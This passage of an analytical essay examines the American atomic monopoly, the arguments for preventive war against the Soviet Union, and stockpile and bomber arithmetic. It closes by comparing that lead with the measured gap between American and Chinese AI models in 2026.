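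Russell may also have been too optimistic in 1947, when he thought the Soviets would probably give way. The bomb seems to have made Stalin less willing to compromise. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union instead of attacking it, warned in 1947 that threats could put the Soviet government in a position where it could not yield even when it made sense to. Russell never publicly answered this argument, which Blitz counts as a weakness.

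According to the printed version of the Westminster talk, Russell was asked about Britain's chances in another war and answered that if Soviet aggression continued, war before the Soviet Union had the bomb would be better than war afterwards, and either would be better than submission. Nigel Lawson, a future British finance minister, heard the talk as a schoolboy and decades later remembered it as a call for a nuclear attack, without Russell's conditions.

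### Why a Soviet promise could not settle the matter

Both governments would have been better off with a bargain than with a war. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in 2006 that a bargain can still fail because of the *commitment problem*. A country that is becoming stronger can promise to go on making concessions, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is strong. In Powell's model, this leads to war when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising country gains more from the shift than the two sides together would lose by fighting.

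Suppose two countries divide something worth 100 a year for two years. If the leader fights now, it has a 90 percent chance of taking all of it for both years, but if it waits until next year, its chance falls to 30 percent. Each side loses 20 in a war.

- If the leader fights now, it can expect 90 percent of 200, minus 20, which is 160.
- If it waits, the rival can offer it at most 100 this year. Next year, the rival has to offer only what the leader could then get by fighting, which is 30 percent of 100, minus 20, or 10. Peace is therefore worth at most 110.

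So the leader fights, even though a better deal exists. If the rival gave up 85 each year, the leader would get 170 and the rival 30, while a war would leave the rival with nothing on average. But in the second year, the rival would have no reason to hand over 85. If the leader's chance of winning fell only to 85 percent, peace could be worth up to 165, and the two could reach a bargain without trusting each other's promises.

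The Soviet Union was in the rival's position. Stalin could have promised in 1946 never to use a future bomb to get his way, but nobody in Washington would have relied on that promise in 1955. International control of mines and reactors was meant to avoid this problem by removing the means of breaking the promise, but the attempt failed.

The model seems to predict a war that did not happen, but its assumption that the leader's best chance comes at the start fits the late 1940s badly. The United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and well over a hundred in the summer of 1949, so its ability to fight an atomic war was improving for most of the monopoly.

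### When would a strike have paid?

A strike meant only to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb had to pass a simple test:

chance of destroying the program × years of delay × yearly value of the monopoly > cost of the war

The numbers below are invented, but they show which factors matter.

| Case | Chance of success | Years of delay | Yearly value | Expected gain | Cost of war | Does it pay? |
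| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good targeting and a short war | 0.8 | 4 | 10 | 32 | 25 | Yes |
| Poor targeting | 0.25 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 25 | No |
| Too early, with little to destroy | 0.8 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 25 | No |
| The Red Army takes western Europe | 0.8 | 4 | 10 | 32 | 100 | No |
| The war ends the rivalry for a generation | 0.8 | 30 | 10 | 240 | 100 | Yes |

The figure for poor targeting is easy to reach with numbers from the period. The 1946 war plan allowed for 35 percent losses, and the accuracy of LeMay's crews implied one hit in four. At those rates, each bomber had about a 16 percent chance of destroying its target. If each succeeded or failed independently, eight bombers, one for each bomb that Trojan assigned to Moscow, would have had about a 76 percent chance of destroying a single site.

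That estimate assumes the crews knew where to go, but American intelligence on the Soviet program was poor. If there was a one-in-three chance that planners had identified the right location, the overall chance of success falls to 25 percent. A larger attack on many cities might have hit some of the plants by accident, but it would have meant a much larger war.

The length of any delay to the Soviet bomb depended on the timing of the strike. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no plutonium complex to bomb, and losing a laboratory and some mines might have set it back a year. By the summer of 1949, destroying the complex would have undone almost three years of work. A strike would therefore have been most useful shortly before the first bomb was ready, but Washington lacked the information to choose that moment. Even after a well-timed strike, the surviving scientists would have known how to rebuild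 everything.

The yearly value of the monopoly is harder to estimate. It included the safety of not facing an atomic rival, which was worth a great deal because the United States feared one. But the monopoly had won few concessions from Stalin.

Russell and Burnham passed the test because they expected war to bring much more than a delay. If it brought world government, or at least lasting American dominance, the benefit would continue for decades and could outweigh even the loss of western Europe. But success would require defeating the Soviet Union and reorganizing it, and 0.8 is far too high an estimate of the chance of that. With the table's other numbers, the chance would have to be more than one in three for war to pass the test. Harmon's committee did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender, so the United States would have had to invade.

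### How a long lead removed the urgency

A strike that passes this test may still be worth postponing. Suppose it is worth 7 this year, as in the first row of the table, and would be worth 9 next year because the United States would have more bombs. If the chance of a Soviet bomb before then is 5 percent, waiting is worth 95 percent of 9, or about 8.6, and the leader should wait. If the chance is 50 percent, waiting is worth only 4.5, and the leader should attack now.

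Most officials were much closer to the first case, because the forecasts they relied on put the first Soviet bomb years away. Anyone who accepted these forecasts could put off the decision from year to year, and the Soviet Union finished its bomb while there still seemed to be time.

Russell reasoned this way in his letter to Marseille. He wrote that talks with professional strategists over the past year had slightly changed his views. They told him that the West would be in a better position in a few years, that the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bombs by then, and that western Europe should recover and organize its defenses before any war. He was inclined to wait, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than sixteen months after he wrote.

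Russell's September 1949 article urged the West to use its temporary advantage to insist on international control. The issue was dated 3 September, five days after the Soviet test ended the monopoly.

This is secondhand evidence from one man, and it does not show that Truman's government ever made such a calculation. Many officials never considered when to attack because they did not want to attack at all. But those who expected an early Soviet bomb seem to have felt more urgency. Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, warned in January 1947 that the Soviets would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise. Gentile places him close to the advocates of preventive war.

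### Why the loudest calls came in 1950

On 25 August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Shortly afterwards, Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, removed him from the Air War College.

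Bernard Brodie, a leading writer on nuclear strategy, wrote to Anderson that the affair had presented his view to the country more forcefully than anything else could have. Brodie later described preventive war as a live issue, at least before 1950, among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans.

Since 1948, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, so nobody could still assume that there were years to spare. The Korean War had begun in June 1950, which made a general war easier to imagine. The United States now had a large stockpile of nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach most American cities only on one-way flights. The United States had lost its monopoly, but it was better able to fight an atomic war than at any time during it.

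The historian Marc Trachtenberg called this superiority a "wasting asset" in the title of an article on American strategy from 1949 to 1954. The Soviet Union was building its own bombs, so the American advantage would be worth less each year. A government in that position is tempted to use its advantage, or at least to take more risks while it lasts. According to a review on H-Diplo, an online forum for diplomatic historians, Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war in the Cold War was much stronger than many scholars have thought.

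The idea explains why the pressure grew after the monopoly ended, but American leaders did not see 1950 as a good time for a showdown. Trachtenberg (1999) writes in *Making Grand Strategy* that the United States made its main decisions to rearm late that year, and that the military balance took two more years to shift. By then Truman was about to leave office, so Secretary of State Acheson had no time to use the new strength to push the Soviets back, as he would have liked.

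The argument for preventive war continued after Eisenhower became president in January 1953. Gilbert's radio commentary *Preempt or Prevent*, based on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, describes a committee under the retired air force general James Doolittle that considered the question that year. But Trachtenberg finds that important members of the new administration opposed an aggressive policy, and that by the end of 1954 the administration had settled for an essentially defensive one.

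Another possibility is that the advocates mainly became easier to hear in 1950, rather than more numerous. Ofstie had written his memorandum two years earlier, but it was classified. Gentile notes that officers were often cryptic about preventive war because the idea went against the American ideal of never striking first.

### Why *NSC 68* rejected preventive war

In April 1950, before the Korean War and Matthews's speech, officials under Paul Nitze of the State Department completed a secret review of American strategy called *NSC 68*. *NSC 68* predicted that by 1954 the Soviet Union would be able to do serious damage to vital centers of the United States in a surprise attack, and that the danger could become disastrous that year if nothing changed. This gave the government a strong reason to consider preventive war, which the review discussed as one of four possible courses. The others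 were carrying on as before, isolation and a rapid military build-up.

According to NSC-68, supporters of preventive war believed that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back its army only because that suited it. Some also thought that free countries would never mobilize enough of their strength except in a war. NSC-68 called this "a powerful argument in the light of history", but said that the free world had to prove it wrong.

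NSC-68's main military objection to preventive war was much the same as the Harmon committee's conclusion: bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. The long war that followed would destroy free institutions in western Europe, which were a large part of what the United States wanted to protect.

They also thought that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and "morally corrosive", even if the public supported the war once it had begun. Even more people abroad would doubt the war was just, especially in western Europe after a Soviet occupation. Those doubts would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards, and victory would do little to settle the ideological conflict between the two systems. If they were right, a war would have brought a delay rather than the lasting settlement Russell and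 Burnham expected.

*NSC 68* allowed for pre-emption. It ruled out an American attack unless the attack was demonstrably a response to a blow that was "on its way or about to be delivered". In that case, it called for the United States to strike first if it could, because the advantage of striking first was growing.

NSC 68 recommended a military build-up instead of a preventive war. The build-up was meant to delay the danger the paper expected in 1954, which would gain time much as a successful strike would. By the paper's own figures, the American economy was about four times as large as the Soviet one in 1949, and the United States was spending only 6 percent of its output on the military, so it could afford to stay ahead for years. This alternative makes a strike harder to justify, because a strike has to be better than the cheapest other way of gaining the same time, not just better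 than doing nothing.

The build-up was an alternative to preventive war, but it also carried a risk of war. Trachtenberg emphasizes that *NSC 68* aimed to roll back Soviet power, not just contain it. Nitze later described the strategy as one of "taking increased risks of general war" to get a satisfactory settlement. He and his colleagues would not start a war to stop the Soviet Union from becoming stronger, but they were prepared to put pressure on it that might lead to one.

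### Conscience, Europe and the chances of success

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Defense Department's files, calls a strong moral aversion to starting wars probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its monopoly. Truman expressed the same aversion in his memoirs, writing that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Memoirs can make a president look more principled than he was at the time, but his government also disowned Navy Secretary Francis Matthews within days of his public call for preventive war.

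Americans were averse to starting a war, but their government was willing to use atomic bombs in one. Truman had approved their use against Japanese cities, and his planners intended to drop them on Soviet cities if war came. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate*, describe a contradiction in American thinking by 1949. Americans saw the bomb as especially suited to aggressors and surprise attacks, which went against their constitutional and military practice, but they also valued it as a cheap and effective source of power. The Constitution posed a practical difficulty because only Congress can declare war, and a public debate there would have warned the Soviet Union that an attack was coming.

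American allies were another obstacle, and historians could give them more weight than they usually do. An atomic attack would have required airfields in allied countries, and the Soviet Union could have bombed or occupied those countries and their neighbors in return. A British government would probably have accepted that risk only to stop an attack that was already on its way.

Many people also doubted that a later war was likely. Kennan thought Stalin much less reckless than Hitler, and *Historical Trends on Preemption* lists this among the reasons calls for preventive war never got a serious hearing. Trachtenberg has since argued that each side was in practice willing to leave the other alone in its own half of Europe, and that only the future of Germany created a real danger of war. The Cold War ended without a general war between the two countries, which shows that war was not inevitable,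 though it doesn't prove that the risk was small.

It is difficult to say how much the moral objection mattered by itself, because during the monopoly the moral and military objections nearly always supported the same decision. Until about the end of 1948, the United States did not have enough bombs to carry out its own war plans, so Truman did not have to choose between his conscience and a promising attack. The years after 1950 are a better test, since the United States could do far more damage and still did not attack. But by then the Soviet Union had its own bombs, and its aircraft could reach western Europe.

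## How did lead, speed and offense dominance act on one another?

The United States had enough atomic bombs to carry out its war plan for less than six months of its nearly fifty-month monopoly. If it also needed spares to replace bombs lost with their bombers, it had enough only after the Soviet test. Its numerical superiority grew for years after the monopoly ended.

### When did the usable lead begin?

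The plan that Harmon's committee studied called for 133 bombs, so the date when the stockpile reached 133 is a reasonable starting point. The official totals are 50 bombs for 1948 and 170 for 1949, and the answer depends on which month they refer to. Norris, Cochran and Arkin, in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, put the stockpile at 13 at the end of June 1947, which matches the official total for that year. If the other totals are also for June, and the stockpile grew steadily in between, it passed 133 in early March 1949. The Soviet test came less than six months later. (If the totals were for December, the stockpile would have passed 133 in September 1949, after the test.)

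The stockpile probably did not grow steadily. The Mark IV, the first mass-produced atomic bomb, went into production in March 1949, so many of that year's bombs may have been built in the last few months of the year. In that case the stockpile might not have reached 133 until May or June, which would cut the usable lead to two or three months.

Many of the bombs were also poor weapons. Norris and colleagues describe the Mark III, the production version of the Nagasaki bomb, as too large and heavy and slow to assemble, with a weak tail. The Department of Energy lists 135 retirements in 1950 and only nine in all earlier years. Some of the 135 bombs were converted rather than scrapped, but the United States evidently replaced or rebuilt much of the stockpile from its monopoly years within about a year of the Soviet test.

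Putting 133 bombs on target would require about 205 bombs at the 35 percent losses that the 1946 plan allowed for. The stockpile reached that size in early October 1949.

Even 133 delivered bombs would not have met the definition of a usable lead, because Harmon's committee did not expect them to decide a war. Planners had separately estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400. The United States had 400 bombs in March 1951.

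### When did it end?

The Soviet test did not give the Soviet Union a way to retaliate, because it used up the only bomb. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian nuclear weapons center in Sarov, puts the Soviet plutonium stock at the end of 1949 at 19 kilograms, about enough for three bombs. American reactors had made about 950 kilograms. In March 1949 the Soviet government had ordered the assembly plant at Sarov to make 20 bombs a year, but the one production reactor could supply plutonium for only about six a year.

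*Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table published by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, lists five Soviet bombs in 1950. Soviet aircraft could reach western Europe, and American planners assumed in December 1949 that the Soviets would bomb Britain early in a war. The threat to Britain also mattered to the Americans militarily, because many of their bombers would have flown from British airfields.

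It is harder to say when the Soviet Union could have seriously damaged American cities. *NSC 68* predicted 1954. Chernyshev says that even in the mid-1950s his country had no delivery vehicles able to reach the United States, though he seems not to count one-way flights. American officials were unsure too. A subcommittee of the National Security Council estimated the Soviet Union's ability to inflict direct injury on the United States up to July 1955, and the Joint Chiefs' representative would neither endorse nor reject its summary.

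The table gives the usable lead in months for each combination of starting and finishing dates. A negative number means the Soviet Union got there first.

| Bombs the United States needs | Date reached | Until the first Soviet test (August 1949) | Until about five Soviet bombs threaten allied cities (end of 1950) | Until serious damage to American cities (mid-1954) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
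| 133, with no losses | March 1949 | 6 | 22 | 64 |
| 205, so that 133 arrive | October 1949 | −1 | 15 | 57 |
| 400 | March 1951 | −19 | −3 | 39 |

The bottom row comes closest to the definition, because it uses the number that planners thought would win a war. In that row, the United States had a usable lead only if it was prepared to lose allied cities, and that lead lasted a little over three years, all of them after the monopoly ended. But the United States had promised in April 1949 to defend western Europe, and a president who took that promise seriously could hardly have ignored a threat to London or Paris.

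### Superiority after the monopoly

The American stockpile grew much faster after the Soviet test than before it.

| Year | US bombs, official | Combined yield (megatons) | US bombs, year-end estimate | Soviet bombs, estimate | US bombs per Soviet bomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 | 5 | 74 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 640 | 25 | 26 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 1,005 | 50 | 20 |
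| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 1,436 | 120 | 12 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 | 2,063 | 150 | 14 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,879.99 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 |

The official columns come from the Department of Energy and the two estimates from CNDP. The Soviet column is the least reliable because Russia has released very little about the size of its stockpile (Kristensen and Norris 2013, *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*). Its figure for 1950 may be a few bombs too low, since the Soviet Union had plutonium for two or three bombs at the end of 1949 and its reactor could have produced enough for about six more during 1950.

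The American lead grew from 364 bombs to 2,857, although the ratio of American to Soviet bombs fell from 74 to 12 by 1953 and then recovered slightly. Neither figure measures how safe the United States was. That depended mainly on how many Soviet bombs could reach their targets, and this number was rising whatever the Americans built.

### Changing one factor at a time

The next table starts with the most favorable version of the usable lead during the monopoly, which runs from when the United States had 133 bombs to the first Soviet test, and changes one thing in each row.

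| Change | United States can carry out its plan | First Soviet test | Usable lead (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | March 1949 | August 1949 | 6 |
| American production runs a year ahead | March 1948 | August 1949 | 18 |
| No espionage | March 1949 | May 1950 | 15 |
| Defenses stop four in five bombers | January 1952 | August 1949 | −29 |
| Correct forecast in 1946 | March 1948 to March 1949 | August 1949 | 6 to 18 |

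**Faster production.** Some of the slowness was a choice. The Army Air Forces' *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945) calculated how many bombs the country should have, and Groves replied that the number was excessive. But plutonium would have limited a bigger effort. At six kilograms each, 133 bombs needed about 800 kilograms, or 84 percent of the plutonium American reactors had made by the end of 1949, by Chernyshev's figure. At a constant rate from September 1944, the reactors would have made 800 kilograms by about February 1949. The real rate varied, so the close match with the actual date is partly luck, but it still suggests that the United States could not have gone much faster with the Nagasaki design and the reactors it had.

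The United States could have moved faster with better bomb designs. By the end of 1947 it was stockpiling cores that combined plutonium with enriched uranium, which was cheaper and more plentiful. In the spring of 1948 it tested the levitated core, which is surrounded by a gap that lets the metal driven inwards gather speed before striking the core. According to Norris and colleagues, this raised the yield by 75 percent for the same amount of fissile material. If Los Alamos had made these improvements a year earlier, the United States could plausibly have gained about a year.

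More bombs would also have required more bombers. In mid-1948 the air force had about 32 aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb. If it lost 35 percent of them on the way in each time, it would have delivered 21 bombs on the first mission, 14 on the second, and about 59 in total before it ran out of aircraft. Without more bombers, it could have delivered fewer than half of a stockpile of 133 bombs in March 1948.

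Without espionage, the Soviet test might have come nine months later, according to the earlier illustrative estimate. That delay would have lengthened the nominal lead by less than a fifth but made the usable lead about two and a half times as long. The American stockpile was growing quickly by then, so the United States would have had about 290 bombs at the time of the test instead of about 190. A delay of two years would have given it more than 400. Espionage almost certainly shortened the usable lead, but the number of months is a guess.

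Better defenses would have raised the number of bombs the United States needed, which is 133 divided by the share that get through. If one bomber in five got through, it would have needed 665 bombs, which it had in January 1952. With the same defenses around allied cities, the Soviet Union would have needed 25 bombs to land five, and by CNDP's estimate it had 25 by the end of 1951. The earlier table's 22-month lead over the Soviet threat to allied cities would then have disappeared.

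Effective defenses on both sides would have hurt the United States more because it relied on bombing, while the Soviet Union relied on its army. But this hypothetical case, in which the attacker loses four-fifths of its aircraft on each mission, is far from anything that existed in 1949. It also overstates what the attacker could do, since an air force with such losses could not keep attacking.

A correct forecast in 1946 that the monopoly would end in August 1949 would have given officials a strong reason to build faster. *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly* (Freedman and Michaels, 2019) argues that the monopoly allowed the United States to avoid hard choices about military policy. Because the Americans expected a long lead, they felt secure and were slower to turn it into usable strength.

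The American response to the Soviet test gives some idea of how officials might have reacted to an earlier warning. The United States built 284 bombs in 1951 and 644 in 1952. If these are fiscal years, the jump began in July 1951, almost two years after the test. With the same delay, a correct forecast in mid-1946 would have increased production from about mid-1948, leaving roughly a year to benefit from it before the Soviet test.

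This is the least certain row. The Korean War caused some of the later build-up, so news of a coming Soviet bomb might have had less effect by itself. A correct forecast might also have led to a more generous offer of international control, or to more support for preventive war, and either could have ended the monopoly differently.

### How the bomb's power shortened the lead

All these calculations hold Soviet effort constant, but that effort depended partly on what the bomb could do. Stalin had known about the American project for years but made the bomb a crash program only after Hiroshima. Holloway writes that Stalin saw the attack as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny it gains in the Far East and give the United States the advantage in the postwar settlement.

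The Soviet Union strengthened its fighter and anti-aircraft defenses, which could have been enough if atomic bombs had been only a somewhat better kind of explosive. But a single bomber that got through could destroy the center of a city, so the only full answer was a Soviet bomb. This advantage for the attacker made the American monopoly more valuable while it lasted, but it also made Stalin willing to accept almost any sacrifice to end it.

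The effect of the bomb's power is hard to separate from the effect of seeing a rival use it. Stalin might have wanted any major weapon that the Americans had. Still, he started a crash program in response to the destruction of two cities, not the earlier reports of the project.

Stalin's reaction could shorten the American lead only to a limited extent. Chernyshev argues that a decision before August 1945 to speed up the work would hardly have brought the Soviet bomb forward, because the country had no uranium. After that date the project already had first priority, and it was held up first by the lack of uranium and then by the wait for its reactor. A faster American build-up in 1947 would have alarmed Stalin, but he could have done little more to speed up the Soviet project. The estimate for faster American production therefore holds up fairly well even though it ignores the Soviet reaction.

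If Soviet fighters had been able to stop four in five American bombers, Stalin might have felt less urgency to build a bomb, and the nominal American lead might have lasted longer. But the lead would have been less useful to the United States.

### Easy to attack with, hard to win with

Offense dominance rests on the claims that attacking is easier than defending and that striking first is an advantage. While only the United States had the bomb, both claims were true of an attack on a single city but not of a whole war.

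The Harmon report predicted that the Soviet army would use up supplies fastest in the first 90 days, while it was overrunning western Europe and the Middle East. The intelligence behind the report indicated that the army could fight this campaign largely from existing stocks, before shortages from the bombing took effect.

They also expected the bombing to cause a psychological crisis in the Soviet Union, which the Allies could exploit only if armed forces followed up quickly. But under the American war plan, the Allied armies would be leaving the continent at that point, with no fixed date for their return.

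Once both sides have the bomb, attacking a city is still much easier than defending it, but striking first no longer gives an advantage if the victim can strike back. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this mutual vulnerability makes states more restrained. He allowed for an exception, which Avey also notes, when one side can destroy the other's entire arsenal in a first strike.

The United States may have been close to that exception for a year or two after the Soviet test, but only if it knew where the Soviet bombs were. At the accuracy and loss rates assumed in the 1940s, eight bombers had about a 76 percent chance of destroying a known site. Suppose the Soviets kept each bomb at a separate site:

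- With one bomb, the chance of destroying the whole arsenal is 76 percent.
- With five bombs, it is 0.76⁵, or about 25 percent.
- With 25 bombs, it is 0.76²⁵, or about 0.1 percent.

These odds would have been better if the United States sent more bombers to each site, and much better if the Soviets kept all their bombs in one place. But even five well-hidden Soviet bombs would have made a first strike very risky for America's allies.

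American commanders did not yet share Jervis's view. Harmon's officers warned that atomic bombing would lead all sides to use whatever weapons of mass destruction they had. The Joint Chiefs accepted this but thought the Soviets would use such weapons to achieve their aims whatever the United States did.

Scholars still disagree about how much nuclear superiority helps a state. Brodie thought a monopoly of atomic bombs would be enough to dissuade the other side from accepting war unless that side was directly attacked. Avey, who quotes him, also cites work by Trachtenberg and by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who find that American nuclear advantages brought significant benefits in the crises of the early Cold War. Matthew Kroenig finds more generally that the state with the larger arsenal tends to win crises. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser think nuclear weapons are useful for deterrence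 but poor tools for compellence.

The Korean War is evidence against the view that a large numerical lead decides disputes. When China was considering whether to enter the war in 1950, the United States had some 300 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five. Holloway reports that Chinese leaders who opposed entry feared an atomic attack, while those in favor argued that China's alliance with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would deter one. China entered the war, and Truman never seriously considered using the bomb there. Fear of Soviet retaliation was only one possible reason. Korea also offered few good targets, attacks on Manchuria or Chinese cities would have widened the war, and America's allies were strongly opposed.

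American superiority may still have mattered in the war, since Truman might have been more cautious without it. But a very small Soviet arsenal was already one factor in an argument about whether to fight the United States.

### The hydrogen bomb

On 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. In this weapon, a fission bomb heats light elements until they fuse and release energy. Los Alamos had worked on the idea during and after the war without finding a workable design, and the Soviet test made the work more urgent. The decision can be read as an attempt to restore the lead by moving to a more powerful weapon.

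The Soviet Union was already pursuing a thermonuclear weapon. Chernyshev dates the first Soviet proposal for one to December 1945. In the autumn of 1948 the physicist Andrei Sakharov suggested a bomb made of alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered work on Sakharov's design and a second one. Truman's decision seems to have added urgency to an existing Soviet effort, which American restraint would probably not have stopped.

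| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government orders or announces the weapon | 31 January 1950 | 26 February 1950 |
| Single-stage hydrogen bomb | Not a comparable step | 12 August 1953, 400 kilotons |
| Two-stage device | 1 November 1952, about 10 megatons | 22 November 1955, 1.6 megatons |

The Soviet bomb of 1953 was an intermediate type, and the United States could approach its yield with fission alone. Norris and colleagues describe American fission bombs of up to several hundred kilotons, one of which entered the stockpile in July 1953. It is fairer to compare the two-stage devices, in which a separate fission bomb compresses the fusion fuel. The American lead in two-stage devices was just under 37 months, about a year shorter than the lead with the atomic bomb.

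The usable lead was even shorter, because the American device of 1952 was a test device. The first thermonuclear bombs entered the stockpile in early 1954, in small numbers and for emergency use, about 21 months before the Soviet two-stage test. The United States still gained an enormous lead in destructive power, as the combined yield of its stockpile rose about fortyfold between 1953 and 1955. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, argues that the Soviets eventually matched every such American advance, and that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it. Scholars who find that superiority helped in crises would dispute the claim that the United States could not take advantage of it.

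The hydrogen bomb also reduced the number of bombs the Soviet Union needed to retaliate. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a 1.6-megaton bomb destroys about 17 times the area of the 22-kiloton bomb the Soviets tested in 1949. In March 1954 Churchill, prime minister again, wrote to Eisenhower that he had been told four or five of the latest hydrogen bombs would kill several million people in London. At that rate, the Soviet Union could threaten Britain with ruin with an arsenal far smaller than the American one.

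Holloway concludes that by the mid-1950s the leaders of all the nuclear powers regarded nuclear war as unacceptable, and knew that the others did too. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders over dinner that a country using the new weapons risked destroying itself. The United States then had roughly fifteen times as many bombs as the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Soviet Communist Party, recalled that he went home encouraged, having realized that "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them".

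## Would a lead in AI erode as the atomic lead did?

The Soviet Union took 49 months to match the American bomb of July 1945. In most tests in 2026, the best Chinese AI models matched American ones released four to eight months earlier. But matching an old model does not end a lead in AI, because the leader has usually released a better one by then. The research organization Epoch AI found that American developers built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025.

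The lead in AI has so far been short but repeatedly renewed. It could grow if AI systems speed up AI research, whereas atomic bombs could not speed up bomb-building.

### A date and a moving gap

The nominal atomic lead ended the day the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, and an American aircraft collected evidence of the test within a week. No equivalent event would mark the end of a lead in AI, so researchers estimate the gap by giving many models the same tasks and working out how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now.

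The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, borrows its method from the statistics of school exams. It assigns each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, then finds the values that best fit the results:

probability that the model solves the task = σ(*θ* − *δ*)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro in score was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

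Converting scores into months is inexact because scores rise in jumps as developers release new models. Counting from the leader's last model that scored below the follower's overstates the gap, while counting from the first that scored above it understates the gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines and compare those.

The American lead in AI can defensibly be put at five months or eight, depending on which American model is used for comparison. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score five months earlier. GPT-5, released eight months before Kimi K2.6, had scored just below it, at 150.

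The same problem affects averages. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been, on average, four months or 8 points behind the best closed ones. (A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what it does. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed model's developer keeps the weights and sells access.) But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate it would take almost seven months to rise 8 points.

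### How wide is the gap?

Epoch AI keeps a running list of its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, published its first estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The same month, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* covered what was then probably the strongest open-weight model.

| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
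| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general capability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
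| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |

The comparison between open and closed models overlaps with the one between China and the United States, because the leading open-weight models of 2026 were mostly Chinese. The overlap is imperfect, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

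AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such tests. In 2025, AISI had estimated the lag at six to ten months, based on its internal tests.

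The measured size of the American lead in AI depends on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI estimated eight months using tests that included some unpublished ones. *How far behind are open models* similarly found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies that may serve the open models badly.

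Some news reports give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports 2.7 percent, from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent. The Stanford figure compares ratings based on which of two answers people prefer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists the best American model at 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one at 1,464. The percentage means little because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, but if these ratings work like chess ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

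Impressions of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, differ widely. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that the model practically equaled Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. A joint test by AISI and CAISI found a wide gap in hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a benchmark of 41 browser vulnerabilities, while the leading American models scored 76.2 percent. Both reports can be right, because building a website and breaking into a browser are different skills.

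It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing, because the reported changes are no larger than the differences between ways of measuring it. AISI's figures suggest that it narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. On Epoch's general index, it widened slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

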